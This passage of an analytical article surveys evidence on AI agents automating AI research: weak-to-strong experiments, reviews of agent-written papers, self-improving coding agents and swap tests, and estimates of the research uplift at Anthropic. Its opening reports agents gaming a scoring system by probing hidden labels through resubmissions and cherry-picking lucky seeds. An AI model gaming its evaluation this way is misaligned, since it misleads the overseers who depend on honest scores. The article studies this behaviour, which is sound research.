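The agents also found several ways to exploit the scoring. In one, they changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label for that example. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. In another, they tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next one. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

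Other shortcuts came from the data. On maths problems, the most common answer was often correct, so an agent could label answers without using the teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also sorted solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Some still worked on the harder test problems meant to check generalisation, because those problems had the same patterns.

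A better test is to apply a finished method to data that wasn't used to find it. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chatbot task to maths and programming, allowing changes only to their settings. The best one worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on programming, apparently because it depended on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse there.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. That may be right, but there is no evidence yet that the gains hold at the scale where Anthropic would use them.

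The successful transfer to two other datasets makes it hard to dismiss the whole result as reward hacking, because at least one method captured something more general than the quirks of its test set. But given the failure with the larger model, a PGR of 0.97 on small models doesn't show that weak-to-strong training is nearly solved.

### Letting the original researchers grade the work

Using a numerical score also means deciding in advance what a good answer looks like, and much research starts with questions that have no such standard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agent couldn't have seen the paper's answer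 in its training data or online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's research question for six days with $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full web access.

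The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who responded expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble began when experiments went badly:

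- **Too little exploration.** The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours.
- **Weak tests.** Both relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The second agent then concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector of the desired kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".
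- **Poor use of criticism.** AI reviewers repeatedly identified the main faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- **Unused resources.** Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after another rejection from its own reviewer.

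Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in contrast to the weak-to-strong experiment. The persona agent ran a fair comparison that overturned its own headline claim, and it reported the result. The agents in this study had no automatic score to raise, which may explain part of the difference, although the two studies also used different models and tasks. The agents' papers still weren't good, but honest reporting let the reviewers see what had gone wrong.

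### How much two rejected papers can show

Conference decisions are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A rejection alone is therefore weak evidence that a paper is bad. These reviews are more convincing because the scores were near the bottom of the scale, the reviewers were confident, and their reasons match the agents' logs.

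The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A future study could reduce both problems by hiding who wrote each paper and including one by a human who had the same six days. The human comparison matters because reviewers reject human work too. In METR's review of software patches, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had previously accepted.

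Nobody knows how well a person would do in six days, since the original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the agents didn't use the time they had. That argument is persuasive about these agents, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be between them and a skilled researcher on the same schedule. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that six days had produced nothing worth publishing.

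To check whether the agent software was to blame, the team repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had mostly used artificial changes, but it again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It also budgeted badly, but in the opposite way from the first agent, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one or writing the paper.

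The study includes only five runs on two questions, counting two early trials. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team also released the reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation. The models tested are now several months behind the best available, a long time in this field, so the study is better evidence about how research fails than about what the newest agents can do.

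### Reliability across runs

Asking experts to grade dozens of attempts would be expensive, so studies like this can't easily measure how consistent an agent is. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) kept some of the open-endedness but used automatic scores. It took five papers that had received special recognition at conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the paper had beaten. An agent had to come up with its own method and outperform the older ones.

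An agent using GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks. One success in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%.

In the successful run, the agent worked on explaining a model's predictions about time series. Its method scored 0.589 on one version of the main measure, ahead of the older method (0.448) and the paper's own (0.463). The agent had found something good, but saying it "surpassed the paper" leaves out that none of its three runs beat the older method on another version of the measure.

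Results varied widely between runs. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the best of three runs reached 80.4% accuracy, but the average was 30.8%. The older method, already in the agent's files, reached 86.8%. Across all five tasks, the agent averaged 39% of the published method's score, and its best runs averaged 76%.

Which of those figures matters depends on how a team would use the agent. If a script can score every attempt, the team can run three and keep the best. For an open question like those in the shadow evaluations, someone has to read all three, and picking the best takes research skill. RSI Bench reports averages, while RE-Bench used the best of several attempts, so their results aren't directly comparable even where the tasks are similar.

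Extra attempts also bring less variety than one might expect. On the forgetting task, Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs and found that all of them combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing weights that earlier categories relied on. Only the names and details differed. Anthropic's agents also converged on similar approaches when nobody assigned them directions.

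The researchers also gave the agent a short description of the method they had removed. It still didn't beat the older methods, which suggests that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than having one. The shadow evaluations found the opposite, with strong engineering but weak research judgement. They used a newer model and a budget 300 times as large, which could explain the difference. If so, earlier agents had the same weakness in judgement but rarely got far enough with the engineering for it to show.

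### Which research skills have good tests

The best-measured skill is improving a known metric when feedback is quick. Hidden tests can show whether an improvement is real, and repeated attempts at dozens of tasks can show how reliably an agent produces one. These tests mostly lack an up-to-date human comparison. Running experiments and repairing code are also fairly easy to assess, because a grader or someone reading the logs can see whether the experiment or code ran.

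There is much less evidence on managing a project, including deciding when to abandon an approach and how to divide a budget. The failures in the logs are clear, but they come from only a few runs. It should be possible to test this skill on a larger scale. For example, a task could begin with a promising approach that its designers know will fail, and the score could depend on how soon the agent abandons it and what it tries next.

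Little research has examined how well agents choose research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own topics and wrote five papers, which two AI models reviewed. The two reviewers' average scores out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and lower still for generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Humans in the shadow evaluations similarly judged the work careful but found that it didn't lead to much.

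AI reviewers are useful judges only if they can recognise good research as well as bad. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't check this because both papers in their study were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the reviewer a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers would test it. A reliable AI reviewer could also provide feedback for training agents to do research.

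It is unclear how much AI progress depends on skills that are hard to test. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. If most of it is raising scores, agents could greatly speed up AI development while still writing papers that NeurIPS would reject.

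## Testing whether an improved agent is better at improving

A score that rises for many rounds doesn't prove recursive self-improvement, because the improver (the part of the system that proposes changes) could have stayed the same throughout.

Suppose an improver removes 20% of an agent's remaining failures in every round. An agent that starts with a 40% success rate will reach 52% after one round and 94% after ten, with no change in the improver. Now suppose the improver gets better, removing 20% of the remaining failures in the first round, 22% in the second and 24% in the third. The agent's gains still shrink, from 12.0 points to 10.6 and then 9.0, because fewer failures remain each round.

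Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove a general version of this. In an ordinary run, each improver works only on the version of the system that existed at the time. If every version is paired with exactly one improver, the data can be explained equally well by assuming the improver makes no difference, and more runs of the same kind don't help. Comparing rounds that start from equal scores doesn't help either. In their example, two systems both score zero, but any improver would gain 0.1 from the first and 0.8 from the second. A later improver that worked on the second system would look far better than an earlier one that worked on the first.

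### The swap test

The direct test, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test, gives both improvers the same starting point:

1. Save one starting system, and fix the model, the tools and the budget.
2. Have the old improver work on one copy and the new improver on another.
3. Score both results on held-out tasks.
4. Repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the average gains.

The new improver is better at improving system s if g(s, I_new) > g(s, I_old), where g(s, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on s within the budget. The fourth step has to rerun the search, because rescoring one finished system measures only the noise in the test.

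*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In the first, both improvers receive the same records of past failures, so the test compares how well they use them. In the second, each improver runs its own experiments, so the test also covers how well it gathers information. The paper recommends reporting each improver's gain as well as the difference, since a new improver could win only because the old one did harm. A new improver may also work well only with the system it evolved alongside, so testing it from several starting systems is worthwhile.

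Researchers more often use a fixed-improver control, in which one loop runs normally and another keeps its original improver. If the normal loop ends with a higher score, changing the improver helped over that run. But the two loops are soon working on different systems, so the result doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one if both started from the same system.

Swap tests are still rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, and 22 of those favoured the new method. Only four ran a swap test with matched budgets:

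- In MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of a released system, compared with 4.9 for the original improver.
- In Sivia, the learned improver also beat the initial one.
- MASS reported a better improver too, but its gains came from model judges, and its results were flat on two benchmarks graded by running code.
- In STOP, the result depended on the model.

The 22 favourable results out of 23 may partly reflect which experiments researchers publish. A swap test can also be too small to be conclusive. One such test for AIDE² had three runs per improver, and the two sides ended at 0.780 and 0.782.

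### Early self-modifying agents

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2024, was an early example. As *Dalek* (2026) describes it, STOP improves a program according to a given measure, then receives its own code to improve. Its performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so this kind of recursion seems to need a sufficiently capable model.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to a full coding agent. In each of 15 rounds, the best version so far reviewed the records of earlier versions, chose an improvement and implemented it. Half of a version's ranking depended on its benchmark score, and a quarter each on cost and speed. Over the run, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

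A gain of 36 points on 50 tasks is too large to be luck, although the score was unstable, falling from 44% to 27% in round 13 and then peaking in the next round. Scores on the same tasks also helped determine which version made the next edit, so the tasks were a tuning set. In another experiment, on maths and science questions, the agent improved little because the reasoning model it called was already strong.

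Some edits could well have made later ones easier. The first version could change a file only by overwriting it, but it soon wrote a tool for editing selected lines, which it could then use on its own code. However, the original agent might have added the same tools if it had made all 15 edits, and the main experiments didn't test this.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of earlier versions so the search can return to one that looked unpromising at first. It tends to pick high-scoring versions with few offspring, and the chosen version edits its own code. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its developers assume that an agent that is better at programming is also better at editing itself, since both are coding tasks. This assumption is plausible, but it is what a swap test would check. Chen and colleagues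 classify the system's own comparison as a fixed-improver control.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to other kinds of work. Part of the original improver is a hand-written prompt that the system can't change. A hyperagent combines the code that does the task and the code that proposes changes in one program, and it can edit all of that program. The researchers ran each version five times for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated robot. The table shows median scores on held-out tasks.

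| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompts adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system beat both controls by statistically significant margins. But the fixed improver still more than tripled the robotics score, so some of the progress did not depend on recursive improvement.

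The zeros for paper review are less dramatic than they look, because the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format and the fixed improver usually failed to correct this. The fixed improver's entire instruction was to modify any part of the codebase, which makes it a weak baseline for an evolved improver. The full system's lead over prompts that people had adapted to each task could be due to chance. Letting the improver evolve therefore replaced some human engineering, but there is no good evidence that it did better than the engineers.

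The control without an archive also kept bad edits, because each new version replaced its predecessor even if it was worse. A loop that keeps only its best version would be a fairer comparison.

### Choosing ancestors by their descendants

A system with an archive has to decide which version to edit next. Both 2025 systems favour high scorers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. They proposed judging each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends.

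Nobody can observe that in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling all the clade's test results so far:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 100, while agent B passes 20 of 50 and its descendants pass 65 of 100. A's own score is higher, 60% to 40%. But A's clade (A and its descendants) has passed 70 of 150 tests (47%) and B's has passed 85 of 150 (57%), so B is the better choice to edit.

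At each step, HGM either creates a new agent or gives an existing one another test:

- It creates an agent when N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, where N is the number of tests run so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.
- To pick a parent, it draws a random plausible value for each clade's pass rate and takes the highest. A little-tested clade sometimes wins the draw, which gives it a chance to prove itself. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.
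- To pick an agent to test, it does the same with each agent's own results.

The method's name refers to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected reward. According to the paper's Theorem 1, knowing the true CMP is enough to make the same decisions, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters.
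- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

HGM only estimates CMP, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its choices are good. To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's guide predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. They left out the best descendant's own branch when calculating HGM's estimate, so that the estimate didn't include the score it was meant to predict. The weighted correlations below give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

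| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

HGM's estimate did best in every column, but its lead on SWE-bench is small without weighting. Part of its advantage may come from sample size. A single agent's score is based on fewer tests than its clade's, so it is noisier, and a noisier measure predicts less well even if it measures the right thing.

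The final agents differed less than the correlations did. All three methods started with an agent that solved 24 of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests, HGM's agent solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Self-Improving Coding Agent's 30. A gap of two tasks is too small to show which method is better. HGM used far less processor time than the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 hours against 1,231), partly because it runs edits and tests in parallel.

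Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search and tested the resulting agent on the roughly 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks outside its tuning set. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human design using the same model. They call this human-level, which is fair because the agent and SWE-agent differ by only one task.

CMP also mixes how strong an agent is with how good it is at improving, which a swap test separates. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a strong agent can have strong descendants even if it is a mediocre improver. That makes CMP useful for deciding where to search, but a high value doesn't show that an agent has become better at improving.

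### Moving an evolved improver to a new task

*Hyperagents* comes closer to testing the improver by itself. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new job, building an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Their measure is

imp@k = score of the best agent after k rounds − score of the starting agent.

The improver stays fixed during those rounds, so imp@k measures its ability at the start of the test. The original improver had a median imp@50 of 0.00, and the evolved hyperagents reached 0.63.

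Chen and colleagues, whose sample closed on 17 October 2026, didn't count this as a swap test because the evolved task code had moved along with the improver. A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November separates them:

| What moved to the new task | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---:|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task code only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
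| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Every run with only the evolved improver beat every run with neither part. If the improver made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. This is strong evidence that these improvers had become better at improving, and the test used a task they had never worked on.

The useful changes were mostly record-keeping: the improvers had built a log of scores and a memory of what earlier edits had done. In one case, a check for lopsided answers showed that a paper reviewer was accepting 99% of submissions, and correcting this raised its accuracy from 49% to 63%.

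The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting grader, like the paper reviewer, scored zero because of its answer format, so the first success could bring a large jump. The budgets also matched only in number of rounds, so an evolved improver could make more model calls within a round, up to a time limit, and may have used more compute.

Other results suggest that the advantage is mainly a head start. When the systems could keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds, those that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. An evolved improver that started from a strong human-designed grader raised the score only from 0.67 to 0.70, or three more correct grades out of 100. A system allowed to rewrite its own rule for choosing parents scored 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532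 for the hand-written rule. These differences could also be due to chance.

### Compounding, steady gains or a plateau

Surveys reach similarly limited conclusions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) finds that some systems improve how they produce later updates "in limited settings", but that studies haven't shown that improvement reliably accelerates. A July 2026 survey with the same main title attributes a large share of the gains from self-editing harnesses to better engineering rather than recursion.

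Testing for acceleration requires a series of swap tests. Researchers would save the improver from each generation and give every one the same starting system and budget. These invented results, in points gained from that common start, show what to look for:

| Pattern | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No recursion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plateau | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
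| Steady gains | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Compounding | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The system's own score could rise in every generation in all four rows. In the second row the improver gets better and then stops improving, in the third it gets better by the same amount each time, and in the fourth each gain is larger than the last. The starting system needs room to improve, since one that already scores 95% can't gain 12 points. The computing needed to produce each new improver also matters, since a growing advantage may not be worth pursuing if every generation takes ten times as much as the one before.

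Early compounding would take many runs to detect. If gains vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 2 points, showing that generation 1 beats generation 0 by 1 point takes about 64 runs of each improver, by the rule given earlier for comparing noisy versions. Showing the 4-point advance from generation 2 to generation 3 in the last row takes only four runs of each. Steady gains and compounding look the same in the table until generation 2, so a test of two improvers can't distinguish them.

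A few studies have come close to this design. STOP measured the improver from each round on the same tasks and starting solutions. Chen and colleagues list two other studies that applied improvers from several rounds to one starting system. Both found that later improvers did better, but neither stated that the budgets matched.

The hyperagents' scores levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of tasks may have held the hyperagents back. If so, the improvers could have kept getting better after the scores stopped rising. To find out, researchers could save improvers from before and after that point and test them on a new task.

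## From lines of code to research output

A swap test works on an agent that researchers can copy and rerun from the same starting point. They can't copy and rerun a company, so estimates of how much AI speeds up its research depend on indirect evidence, such as the amount of code its staff produce. These estimates are meant to measure researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done per unit of time. An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything, including thinking and meetings, at twice the normal speed.

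### Anthropic's eightfold rise

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025.

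Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. The company also describes the baseline inconsistently. Its introduction compares the quarter with 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the start of the rise. Although it refers to the "typical engineer", the figure seems to be an average, which a few very prolific people could raise.

### How much research eight times the code implies

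Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to answer this in a July 2026 note. He starts with the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard way for economists to describe production that needs more than one input. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, their research output is

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β).

Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged. Researcher uplift is then

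U = M^β.

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, which gives 8^0.5 = 2.83.

Kwa acknowledges that the result depends heavily on β. The uplift is 1.87 if β is 0.3 and 4.29 if β is 0.7. Since 8 is 2³, the model gives an uplift above 2 only if coding used to take more than a third of researchers' time. Anthropic could settle the value of β by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI.

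Cobb-Douglas also makes a fixed assumption about how easily code can replace other work. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model lets this vary through a number σ. When σ is 0, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, like a bolt without a nut. When σ is high, the two are nearly interchangeable, and σ = 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, then

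U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Anthropic published M but not g, so Kwa finds the values of g and U that fit M = 8 for each σ:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

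The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, researchers move their time away from coding, so each remaining hour must have become far more productive for total code to rise eightfold. When σ is high, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup per hour is enough, but the extra code is worth more. Near σ = 1, the change in uplift is approximately

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β)[(ln M)²/2 − ln M](σ − 1).

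The part in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 it is only 0.08.

So the stability is partly a coincidence, and it will disappear if code output keeps rising. With 20 times as much code, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 would increase the uplift from about 3.4 to 6.0.

Very low values of σ don't fit the data. At σ = 0 and β = 0.5, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. At σ = 0.3, researchers would now be spending only 3.5% of their time on code, which Kwa finds implausible. Both arguments assume that people write code only when it is the best use of their time.

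AI probably also speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than writing code that controls an expensive training run. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if each kind took half of all coding time before AI, low-stakes code would now be 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times. Varying the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

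### Subtracting the churn

These estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but agents tend to use more lines for the same job. METR's early-2025 trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Among the ten developers who finished tasks under both conditions, AI-assisted changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long as unassisted ones. Kwa uses a central figure of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. With that adjustment, Anthropic's code output would have risen about 4.4 times, and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08.

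The ten developers used models that are long out of date, but 1.83 is plausible because it falls within the range for newer agents on LoopsBench.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by much more than a factor of two. Output per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it has more than tripled since. If newer models are no wordier than those of late 2025, that later increase is real. Even if all of the earlier rise was padding, code output would still have grown 3.2 times, which implies an uplift of about 1.8. But people who merge more code have less time to read it, so the padding could have grown along with the output.

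A second correction discounts code that works but hardly matters. Kwa says people at METR now generate plenty of it, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The CES model already includes diminishing returns to code, so a further discount is needed only if people write more of this low-value code than the model predicts.

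Useful code can also contribute little to research. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but Anthropic would be unlikely to have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, and they probably did little for its next model.

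The third correction is for time people spend coding with AI because they enjoy it. In Kwa's model, hours spent coding are evidence that the code is valuable, so an engineer who builds dashboards for fun makes the uplift look larger than it is. Nobody has measured how common this is at Anthropic.

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 and thinks one below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush considers an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's first formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush is also more worried about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average could shift as different kinds of staff start or stop coding.

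But the model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made researchers' other work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

Rush's objection seems right to me about the threshold of 2, because modest corrections can move the estimate to either side of it.

### Whether extra code becomes finished work

Data from other companies offer a rough check on whether more code means more output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that use the same engineering analytics platform, comparing firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding agents increased the lines of code added by 30%. The number of finished tasks rose too little to distinguish from chance, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. The tasks also did not become larger, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would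 take an engineer.

If coding is half of all work, Kwa's first formula predicts that 30% more code brings 14% more output, slightly above that limit. The mismatch is small, and it disappears if coding took 40% of the time at these firms. Still, it suggests that the formula is more likely to overestimate the gain in output than to underestimate it.

Chen and Stratton trace the lost gains to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Kwa's model leaves out this effect because it treats the other work as independent of the amount of code. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck at the company too.

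### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. R&D speedup is the factor by which AI assistance raises the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on compute. To convert one into the other, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

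pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 gives 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. As the labour exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the research speedup from an uplift of 2.83 rises from 1.4 to 2.1 times, and the uplift needed to double research speed falls from 10 to 2.7.

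Greenblatt also includes a step that Kwa leaves out. The formula covers research, such as finding better algorithms, which Greenblatt thinks accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from training on more compute, and faster researchers don't change that. On this view, doubling the pace of all AI progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. The table applies both versions to the estimates so far, along with Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic in spring 2026:

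| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Kwa's conversion | With Greenblatt's extra step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight times the code, Cobb-Douglas | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Low-stakes code sped up more | 2.33–2.66 | 1.59–1.71 | 1.39–1.48 |
| Also corrected for wordiness | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.27–1.33 |
| Rush's example | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

In April 2026, Anthropic described its own acceleration as "well short of" a doubling of overall progress. Every row is compatible with that, although 1.77 only barely.

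Progress can be fast even when the R&D speedup is modest, because the speedup excludes growth in compute. In one of Kwa's examples, compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then go about five times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two.

### What people report and what trials find

Researchers give higher numbers when asked directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the marginal code. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt thinks a fourfold uplift is very unlikely and says well-informed employees would estimate something closer to 1.5 times.

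There is good reason to distrust such estimates. METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

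Those tools are obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed may persist, since working with an agent can still feel faster than it is.

In a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. For one of the three value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. Median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed.

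The speedup in work and the gain in research output can differ greatly. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speedup for the week is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website adds almost nothing to the research.

METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent those with strong views about AI.

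### Why the trials have become hard to run

METR began its second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. The estimate for the original group went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving, although the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes that group's result as essentially unchanged.

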